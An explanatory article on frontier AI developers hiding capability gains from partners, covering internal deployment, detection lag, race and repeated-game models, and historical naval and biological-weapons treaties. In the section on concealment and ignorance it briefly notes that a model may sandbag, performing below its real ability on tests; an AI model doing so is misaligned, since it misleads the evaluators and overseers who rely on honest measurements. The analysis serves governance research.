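# Undisclosed capability expansion among cooperating AI developers, and the disclosure commitments meant to limit it

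## What undisclosed capability expansion is

Undisclosed capability expansion occurs when an AI developer's systems become more capable and the developer does not tell its partners at the time. Those partners are usually also rivals. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, compete for customers and staff, but they also share findings about safety and security, and some of their leaders want to slow development down together.

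Suppose two of them, A and B, agree in January to share what they learn about dangerous model behaviour, and to hold off on training anything much stronger until they can monitor their models better. In March, A trains a stronger model anyway. A doesn't announce or sell the model, but its engineers use it to write code and run experiments for the next one. B keeps to the agreement and goes on testing safeguards against the kind of model both companies had in January. B learns of the new model in September, when A puts it on sale. The time between a hidden expansion and the moment the other parties learn of it is called the detection lag, which in this example is six months.

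Every safety finding that A sent to B in those months may have been accurate. But B lacked a disclosure commitment, which is a promise or duty to reveal specified facts about capabilities, compute or plans to named recipients by a deadline.

### Capability, compute and the stages of training

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently it performs them, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because the same model can do more with better tools or more time. Compute is the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers measure it in FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) or chip-hours.

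Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts this model to particular tasks, for example by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training usually needs less compute than pretraining but a lot of human labour.

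Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Definitions differ on whether the term covers models that are also available to customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) restricts it to systems available only to the developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) includes any model that does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining training infrastructure, even if customers can buy it too.

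The wider definition includes differences between a company's public product and its internal systems, which the narrow one can miss. A company may sell a model and run a more capable configuration of it in-house that has fewer safeguards, can access company code and is allowed to launch training runs. It may also keep its large base model and sell cheaper models distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs), as one interviewee in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected. In both cases, an outsider who tests the public product will underestimate what the company has.

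### How capability grows unseen

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists the signals that make a released model visible to outsiders: user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage, and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders have to examine what goes into the model or find an insider who will talk. How much they can learn depends on where the capability gain comes from.

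A larger training run is the easiest kind of expansion to spot. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, so one such run would have used around half of its chips for three months. Outsiders can count the buildings, suppliers and electricity that hardware on this scale needs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise says that checking the amount and allocation of compute is feasible, because compute is measurable and few companies hold it. But a count of chips only shows how large a run a company could start. A already had its chips in January, and in March it changed what they were used for. Detecting that change requires an instrument on the site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre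 Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chips can detect training inside a workload that the operator has declared as inference (the running of a finished model).

Capability gains from better algorithms are much harder to observe than gains from more compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a new training method needs only a third as much compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP produces roughly the model that would previously have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP, without requiring more chips or electricity. Published research used to disclose such gains, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that developers increasingly leave these insights unpublished for commercial reasons. It is uncertain how much AI progress comes from algorithmic efficiency. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi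 quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, who thinks (in a personal capacity) that efficiency gains are a very large component of the current acceleration. If so, a disclosure commitment that counts only compute misses a good part of the capability expansion it is meant to cover.

More post-training can greatly improve a model without a new pretraining run. Epoch estimates in the Transformer article that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. thezvi reads OpenAI's own pretraining scores as nearly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that the company's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason step by step. Outsiders can test a released model before and after such work, but for an unreleased model they can only guess from indirect traces, perhaps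 hiring or purchases of specialised training data.

A developer can also make a model more capable without changing it by using more computation for each answer. Researchers call this inference-time scaling. The model works through more intermediate steps before it responds, which lets it solve harder problems. Customers can see the price and speed of the version they buy, but not whether the company's own staff run the same model with far more computation. Someone outside the building would probably struggle to tell chips serving in-house researchers from chips serving customers. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of internal inference goes to internally deployed models, partly because inference compute can raise capabilities far beyond what training compute would suggest.

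Finally, AI can speed up the research itself. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI systems find software improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. Many copies could work in parallel around the clock, though a shortage of compute or difficulty fitting AI into real research work could weaken the loop. There is little empirical evidence on how strong it might become. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models, and he thinks an avalanche of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. These are a company's account of its own work and a forecast, but Pachocki can see the internal models.

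B could look for signs of such a loop at A in public sources. Chan and colleagues think third parties could use these sources to estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its compute, though both are weak evidence about capability. For more sensitive measures, such as how far the company relies on AI in high-stakes decisions, they suggest confidential reports to governments.

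The remaining way to learn the capability level of a secret project is through people, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and official interviews. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* said that leaks and boasting make secrecy harder to keep. Even so, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but the interviewees know the field.

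### Concealment, trade secrecy and ignorance

When B finds out in September, it knows that A said nothing. It doesn't know why.

A may have concealed the model, meaning that it knew of the gain, knew that B was relying on there being no gain, and either kept quiet or sent a misleading report. Competition gives A a motive to do this. Stix and colleagues argue that if the first company to reach very advanced AI takes most of the market, a lack of public information becomes a strategic advantage.

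But much of the industry's silence is ordinary trade secrecy, which breaks no promise. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pretraining metrics as data that companies typically guard closely. Bengio and colleagues accept that limits on disclosure are sometimes necessary to protect intellectual property. Secrecy can also have safety reasons. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, approve of the months that major models spend in internal testing before release, and they warn that a newly trained model is a prime target for theft. B is equally uninformed whether A is deceiving it or keeping ordinary trade secrets. The difference depends on what A promised, and a disclosure commitment identifies particular facts that A may no longer keep to itself.

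A's report can also be honest but wrong, because A may not know everything its model can do. Some capabilities emerge unexpectedly during training and are hard to predict even with full information about the setup. Stix and colleagues point out that developers may discover what a model can do only by using it. A's engineers could have had the model for weeks before noticing that it was good at breaking into computer systems. Pachocki says much the same of OpenAI's next models. OpenAI tracks log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) of unseen data, where lower is better. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once the score falls to about 0.68–0.70, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them today. A model may also sandbag, that is, perform below its real ability on a test.

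Penalties may deter concealment, but they do little about ignorance. The remedy for ignorance is more and better testing, or a duty to report things that a developer can measure without understanding them, such as compute or log-perplexity. Concealment and ignorance also overlap. A company that hid a capability can claim not to have noticed it, and a company that must report dangerous capabilities has a reason not to look very hard for them.

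### Two harms

Miscoordination, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, occurs when actors share a goal but fail to align their behaviour. A and B both want adequate safeguards, but B spends six months building them for a weaker frontier than the one that exists. Without B knowing it, its tests, monitoring tools and advice to governments are all out of date. Others lose time too. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months between a capability's internal arrival and its public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which cybersecurity firms, for instance, find and patch weaknesses before attackers get comparable tools. These firms and others can't use that time if they don't know the buffer has started.

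The other harm is a race that neither company wants, which can start even if neither has hidden anything. B cannot tell whether A is keeping its word, and if B trusts A and is wrong, B falls behind. A cautious B therefore plans for the worst and speeds up, and A does the same for the same reason. Companies are under pressure to race even without this suspicion. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace progress jointly.

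Disclosure clearly helps with miscoordination, but its effect on racing is less certain, and formal race models support this doubt. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer publicly reveals a large shift of compute towards internal use, competitors may feel compelled to accelerate their own internal research. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies might withhold information to reduce racing. If B had known about A's model in March, it would have been better prepared, but it might also have abandoned the agreement in April.

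### Five questions for any disclosure commitment

Whether a commitment would have helped B depends on its terms, and five questions bring out most of what matters.

1. What does the developer reveal? Figures on compute catch a larger training run and miss better algorithms. Pretraining scores can register both, but OpenAI concedes that step-by-step reasoning leaves the score where it was while raising capability drastically. Test results can reflect a gain from any source, provided that someone has thought of the right test and run it on the internal version.

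2. To whom? The recipient may be a rival, a government, an auditor or the public. Charnock and colleagues would give details of how internal models relate to public ones to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay, and would keep compute figures that might feed a race in confidential channels. This protects A's secrets. It reassures B only if the auditor may tell B something, even if that is no more than "A is within the limit".

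3. How soon? The same proposal has developers report benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The calendar deadline is the sturdier half of that rule, since internal systems, as Kwon and Casper note, tend to change continuously and without fixed versions, which leaves room to argue about what counts as major. Had A owed B such a report, the lag would have been three months at most.

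4. Who checks? Verification means checking a disclosure by means that do not rest on the discloser's word. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the ability to do this as something on which the political feasibility of agreements between states can hinge. Public claims by AI companies mostly fall short of it at present. Chaudhury, in *From Claim to Check*, took 61 claims by 12 model developers and tried to validate them using only the information released alongside; 21% were directly verifiable. (This was a proof of concept with a custom scoring scheme, so the exact figure deserves little weight.) Nuclear plants in the United States, by contrast, have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

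5. What does a false report cost? It might bring a fine, expulsion from the arrangement, public embarrassment, or a partner that resumes training. If the cost is smaller than the value of the lead, a developer that is willing to lie has every reason to. If it falls equally on lies and honest mistakes, developers will learn to test less and report vaguely. A and B had settled nothing on this point in January, so in September B could stop sharing its findings or start a larger run of its own.

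## What race models say about hiding and revealing capabilities

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technology, and their results bear on whether B would have acted more safely had it known about A's new model in March. Information about rivals sometimes makes a disaster more likely in models of a single contest, where each competitor decides once how careful to be. In models where competitors watch each other and respond over time, learning about rivals too slowly is usually the bigger problem.

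### A single contest

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so each team must choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of finishing first. The model has five parts:

- Capability (c) is a team's skill at building AI. Each team gets a random value between 0 and an upper limit µ, with every value equally likely.
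- Safety (s) runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

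The limit µ sets how much skill matters. When µ is small, teams are so close in skill that the team that skimps most on safety tends to win, but when µ is large, the gaps in skill are usually too wide to close by skimping.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs. They do this under three information conditions. For two teams, the results are:

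- No information: neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose s = µ/2e.
- Private information: each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(1 + e), so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- Public information: both capabilities are common knowledge. The leader's choice depends only on its lead, Δ, and it chooses s = Δ/e. If it were any safer, the other team would gain by cutting precautions and overtaking it.

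In every case s stops at 1. Averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

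Public information can be worse than private information. Suppose e = 1, µ = 2, and the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader knows it is near the top of the range, so it chooses a safety level of s = 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If both capabilities are public, the second team sees that it can win by dropping all precautions. The leader can then stay in front only by cutting its safety to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90%.

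With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, the effect reverses. Under private information, the leader worries that its rival could be close behind, so it chooses s = 0.6 and runs a 40% risk. Under public information, it sees that its rival is far behind and takes full precautions.

So publicity makes close races more dangerous and lopsided races safer, and its average effect depends on how common each kind is. Under private information, a risky outcome requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak. For two teams, the chance of that falls in proportion to 1/µ² as µ grows, while the chance that the top two are close falls only in proportion to 1/µ. This is why public information is more dangerous than private information when skill matters a lot. The paper's summary, that danger rises the more teams know about each other's capabilities, is too strong, as the table's fourth row shows.

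In the model, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities are always at least as safe as two teams that know something, but this result is not much use to A and B. Armstrong and colleagues justified the no-information case by arguing that teams in 2013 did not know how hard AI was or which route led to it. A frontier developer now tests its own models constantly and has at least a rough idea of where it stands. In practice, A and B must choose between private and public information, and neither is always safer in the model.

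### Luck and waiting

The more capable team always wins in this model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but add luck. A competitor with a lead of k, after subtracting the capability given up for precautions, wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−mk)). They call m the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when m is 1 and 73% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, which reproduces the earlier model.

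Adding luck reverses the result about information for much of the range. With enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. In a close race without luck, a tiny cut in safety can change who wins, so both sides cut. Luck makes such a cut much less valuable, so two competitors who know they are close quickly restore their precautions. Under private information, most of the danger comes from competitors who know they are weak. Luck changes their behaviour more slowly and also lets them win more often.

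It is hard to say where AI companies fall on this scale. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. Larger training runs seem to belong in the first group and new algorithms in the second. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is difficult to quantify, so a company deciding whether to publish would have to guess its value.

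They also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser can cause a disaster too, both sides take fewer precautions under all three information conditions, because neither gets the full benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI companies better, since a second-placed developer's model can also do harm.

The historical examples that Emery-Xu and colleagues use show how hard their theory is to test. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build intercontinental missiles. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a race made worse by private information. They count the space race as one made worse by public information,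 because the launch of Sputnik showed that the two countries were close. But Sputnik was launched in the same month as Khrushchev's boast, and the same American government was reacting to both. South Africa, a cleaner case, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that gradually learn about a technology and, in each period, either deploy it or wait until they understand it better. Both always know how much progress the other has made, so the model does not compare secrecy with openness. It compares the danger of a close race with that of a race with a clear leader. If enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working, the laggard risks deploying it, and the danger falls if the laggard catches up. If enmity is moderate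 or the laggard is too weak to win, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

So it matters what companies disclose, as well as whether they disclose anything. If A reveals only how capable its model is, the gap between A and B stays the same. If A also reveals how it built the model, B may catch up. Stafford and colleagues expect greater openness to calm some close rivals and to turn laggards that had no chance into rivals worth worrying about.

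Sharing safety research has a similar problem in their model. With enmity at 0.3, both sides hold back while the most advanced version available to them has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time someone deploys it. If researchers reduce that chance to just under 17%, both sides deploy immediately, and the overall risk rises. Larger safety improvements do reduce the overall risk. A and B were sharing this kind of research, but the model leaves out the feedback a company gets from customers, regulators and courts.

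### The detection lag that an agreement can survive

None of these models includes an agreement. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements for future work and note that information has a different role under an agreement, because each side can make its behaviour depend on what the other does.

Without that possibility, agreements look hopeless. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong, because racing adds catastrophic risks that fall on the winner too. But even if the payoffs are right, they describe a single decision, and A and B face the same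 decision every month.

In this example with invented numbers, two companies each earn 3 a month while both hold back. A company that secretly expands while its partner holds back earns 5 a month until the partner finds out, after T months. The agreement then ends, and both race openly and earn 1 a month each. Each company values a payoff next month at d times the same payoff today, where d is the discount factor.

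Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5 a month for T months and 1 a month after that, which comes to (5 − 4d^T)/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5 − 4d^T, or d^T ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At d = 0.9, the agreement survives a lag of about 6 months, since 0.9^6 (0.53) is above one half and 0.9^7 (0.48) is below it. At d = 0.8, it survives a lag of only 3 months. A's model stayed hidden from B for 6 months, so the agreement would have been barely worth keeping at d = 0.9 and not worth keeping at d = 0.8. A duty to report every 90 days would bring the lag within the limit in both cases, if the reports were true.

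The discount factor, d, reflects both impatience and the chance that the race will end. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the race will be over by the next, because someone has won or a government has stepped in, its d can be at most 0.9; with a 20% chance, it can be at most 0.8. Companies that expect a decisive breakthrough soon therefore need much faster detection than companies that expect to compete for decades. If both companies knew which month would be the last, neither would have a reason to hold back in that month or, working backwards, in any earlier month.

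The other fragile assumption is that a cheater loses its advantage once its partner finds out. Suppose A's head start is worth an extra 1 a month even after B starts racing, so A gets 2. The threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 0.67, and the longest tolerable lag at d = 0.9 drops from 6 months to 3. If the head start leaves A with 3 a month, A has nothing to lose from discovery and no detection system will deter it. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research enough for a small lead to grow by itself, and that possibility is the main reason to doubt that a result from repeated games would hold between frontier developers.

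### Missed cheating and false alarms

Real monitoring may miss cheating for a long time or flag cheating that never happened, so it doesn't reveal the truth after a fixed number of months.

Monitoring can deter cheating even if it misses it in most months. Suppose the payoffs are the same and a monitor has a fixed chance of catching a cheater each month. At d = 0.9, a chance of about 11% is enough to make restraint worthwhile, even though a cheater would go undiscovered for nine months on average. At d = 0.8, the chance must be at least 25%. A cheater might go undiscovered for two years, but it might also lose the agreement next month, and the early months count most.

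False alarms are more damaging. Suppose the monitor wrongly reports cheating with probability f each month, and any report ends the agreement for good. Both companies then expect the agreement to collapse eventually whatever they do, so they have less to lose by cheating. The condition for restraint becomes (d(1 − f))^T ≥ 0.5, so false alarms have the same effect as extra impatience. At d = 0.9, a 5% monthly rate cuts the tolerable lag from 6 months to 4, and a 10% rate cuts it to 3. Rates like these seem plausible for AI, because a company that moves chips from training to serving customers and back could easily look as if it were cheating.

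The companies could respond to an alarm by racing for a while and then returning to the agreement. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but the racing must last long enough that a real cheater loses more than it gained. At d = 0.9, 3 months of racing is enough if the detection lag is 2 months, but a 6-month lag requires 21 months. When detection is slow, the punishment may have to be so long that one mistake does almost as much harm as ending the agreement.

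### Showing that a company has stopped

A can also have the opposite problem, where it has stopped but can't show it. Fudenberg and Koh study this in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which is about companies from the start. They begin with remarks from January 2026 by two chief executives. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

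In one model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm with better technology earns more, but as long as either firm is advancing, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too.

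Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind while its rival unknowingly carries on, and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain. If the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot beyond the safe level is at most proportional to the delay.

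The last version of the model adds distrust, with each firm thinking its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however good the monitoring. When trust is high, two reasonable firms will almost certainly stop. At levels in between, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. Faster detection can backfire here. If firm B will soon find out whether firm A has stopped, B may prefer to wait and see, and A may reason the same way. Even faster detection solves this problem, because a firm then loses very little by stopping first.

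This model fits A and B better than the single-contest models do, but it leaves out the event that started their trouble. A had promised to hold back but started again in March, and no firm in the model can restart after stopping. News in the model is also never wrong, because a firm either receives proof that its rival has stopped or hears nothing. In practice, a company would have to keep proving that it is not training a stronger AI model anywhere.

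### How people behave in simulated races

The models assume that competitors choose by calculation. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually play. Paired participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

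Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People behaved almost identically whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest was imitation. People were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had. Falling behind also mattered, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players who had just seen both sides play Safe, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. The result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the pattern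 seems to disappear or reverse. Since these analyses were exploratory, someone should repeat the experiment before anyone bases policy on the results.

Fernández Domingos and Han always let players see each other's moves, so their experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made people more careful. It does suggest how B might react to learning in March that A had broken the agreement. Company boards have lawyers and more time to decide than the participants had, but they also have investors who notice when the company falls behind.

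Simulation games are less controlled but closer to the real setting. In *Intelligence Rising*, players take the roles of governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects the impressions of the game's three lead facilitators after 43 games between 2020 and 2024. In their experience, governments and the public were always catching up with the effects of the previous generation of AI. Players running companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, trust was difficult and deception was common.

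Theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or of algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games, and teams often reached the most powerful kind of AI at about the same time. If these patterns are realistic, the private-information case may not last long, and close races, in which public information does the most harm, may be common.

This is weak evidence, though. It consists of three people's recollections, without counts of how often each thing happened, and the game's designers built it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. Players also don't risk a lawsuit or their reputation when they deceive each other in an afternoon's game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues show that concealment comes easily to people in these roles, but they don't show how often real companies would choose it.

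### Whether disclosure makes a race worse

Three separate worries support the case against disclosure. First, B may learn that A is only slightly ahead and drop its precautions to overtake it, as in the close race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Second, a disclosure may reveal methods that help B catch up. Third, a disclosure shows what is possible. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a leading and a lagging state deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. They are more inclined to race when both are confident that it can be built. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more situations, because neither side is sure that there is anything to win. A company that announces a breakthrough removes some of that doubt for everyone.

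Companies may also have selfish reasons to disclose. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists motives that economists have found in models of patent races, including showing strength and scaring cautious competitors out of the race. When a company reveals its position, as OpenAI did by publishing its pretraining scores, rivals may not be able to tell whether it is trying to slow the race or win it.

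One reply is that competitors without information often overestimate their rivals and keep racing. The United States hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly sharing its true missile numbers. Credibility matters here because Khrushchev's boast was also a disclosure.

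AI makes it harder to guess who is stronger. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. Two states could go to war because each believes it is stronger. Similarly, two companies can each believe they are about to win and take risks that neither would take if it knew the truth.

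Another reply is that secrecy undermines cooperation, even if it makes a single contest safer. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach. In the repeated game, it removes the only incentive for restraint. If B can't find out whether A is cheating, A gains by cheating at any discount factor, and B knows it.

These replies work best for a narrow kind of disclosure, such as an auditor's bare assurance that A is within the limit. That assurance gives B a reason to keep holding back and very little information that would help it race. But this is true only while A complies. If the auditor reports a breach, B learns that A is ahead and has stopped holding back. If the gap is also small, B is in the position of the team with a capability of 1.7.

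## Arms treaties whose members expanded in secret

Rival governments have made disclosure commitments to each other for about a century, and in two cases historians now know what some of them hid. In the 1930s, several navies agreed to limit the size of their warships and to tell each other in advance what they would build. In 1972, states agreed to ban biological weapons but set up no inspection system.

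### What the naval agreements required

In the Anglo-German agreement of June 1935, made through an exchange of letters, Germany promised to keep its fleet permanently at or below 35% of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's fleets. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) sets no size limit for individual ships and does not require Germany to give notice of planned ones.

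The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, which Britain, the United States and France signed in London in March 1936, was much more demanding. It capped battleships at 35,000 tons and required each member to report its plans to the others:

- In the first four months of each year, it had to send its building programme, with the number of ships of each type and the calibre of their largest guns.
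- At least four months before laying a keel, it had to send the ship's displacement (its weight, measured by the water it pushes aside), length, beam, draught, speed, guns and other particulars. If it made an important change before laying the keel, the four months started again.
- Within a month of completing the ship, it had to send the same particulars for the finished vessel.

The reports went only to the other members, who had to keep them confidential until the sender published them. Nobody checked the reports, and the treaty set no penalty for false ones. Members could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built an oversized ship, but only after three months' notice and consultation.

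Germany accepted similar duties in a second agreement with Britain. *Naval Agreement Ratified* (The Press, 1937) reported that this agreement came into force in November 1937 and ran parallel to the London treaty.

### The Bismarck

German shipbuilders laid the keel of the battleship Bismarck on 1 July 1936, between the two Anglo-German agreements. That month, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Germany told Britain that the ship would displace 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet.

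The Bismarck's declared beam was accurate, but the ship was heavier and deeper than declared. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, lists the finished ship at 41,673 tons, 19% over the declared figure, with a draught of 28.5 feet, about 2.5 feet more than declared. Both tonnages are for standard displacement, which excludes fuel. The Battleship Bismarck Website gives a higher tonnage that would make the excess 24%. Most of the undeclared weight is accounted for by the extra draught, which adds roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tons on a hull almost 800 feet long and 118 feet wide.

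The false figures also misled Britain about what the ship was for. The Royal Navy's Director of Naval Construction concluded from the broad beam and shallow draught that Germany meant to use it in the Baltic, against the Soviet Union. Some naval intelligence officers had doubts by early 1937, but they couldn't measure the ship. In May 1941 the Daily Express (1941) quoted an officer who had watched the Bismarck sink and thought it "certainly much bigger than the 35,000 tons she was supposed to be". By August 1942 the US Navy's Division of Naval Intelligence listed the Bismarck's sister ship, the Tirpitz, at 41,500 tons, which was almost exact.

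So Britain suspected the truth within about a year and had good evidence after about five. Larger lies were easier to detect. In the Nuremberg trial transcript on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Admiral Erich Raeder, the former head of the German navy, agrees that any foreign expert who saw two other ships at sea would have noticed that they had grown from 10,000 tons to 26,000.

An excess of 19% is harder to see, and a smaller one may not be deliberate. The same website's figure for Britain's King George V, laid down in 1937, is about 9% over the treaty limit. Ships often gain weight as builders add equipment, so even an accurate measurement could have left the two governments arguing about intent.

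In April 1939 Germany ended the 1935 agreement and the part of the 1937 agreement that required the two countries to exchange information. The German Government wrote in its memorandum that this exchange naturally depended on "a relationship of open confidence" between the partners. On that view, the two countries owed each other reports only while they trusted each other, when the reports were least needed.

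### The Yamato class

Japan exceeded the limits of the earlier naval treaties while it was a member. Its Nachi-class cruisers, for example, were at least 1,000 tons over their 10,000-ton limit. In 1934 it announced that it would leave those treaties, and it never signed the 1936 one. Its Yamato-class battleships, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, therefore broke no treaty, but they show how well a state could hide a very large ship.

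Other navies had some good information early on. In December 1936, almost a year before Japan laid the Yamato's keel, the American ambassador in Tokyo reported to Washington that naval attachés thought battleships of 50,000 tons were possible, and that the British had information about tests of 18-inch guns (Grew, 1936, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*). He also passed on press reports of a speech in which Japan's navy minister said that publishing future plans would harm national security and drag Japan into naval competition. The same worry about disclosure appears in the race models.

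By February 1938, British politicians were asking about Japanese ships of 43,000 tons. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told Parliament of "persistent and cumulative reports" of oversized ships, according to Hansard (1938), the official record of debates. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to assure them that the reports were false and warned that they would otherwise resume their freedom to build. A week later, Japan refused to give any information or discuss future limits (Hansard, 1938). In June, the three governments raised their own limit to 45,000 tons.

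They had correctly concluded that Japan was building bigger ships, but their figure was still about 20,000 tons too low. According to NavWeaps, American intelligence officers did not have a good idea of the ships' size until early 1944, and a prisoner confirmed it that September. By then the Yamato had been in service for more than two years.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It allows work on dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, including vaccines and defence. A member that suspects cheating can consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

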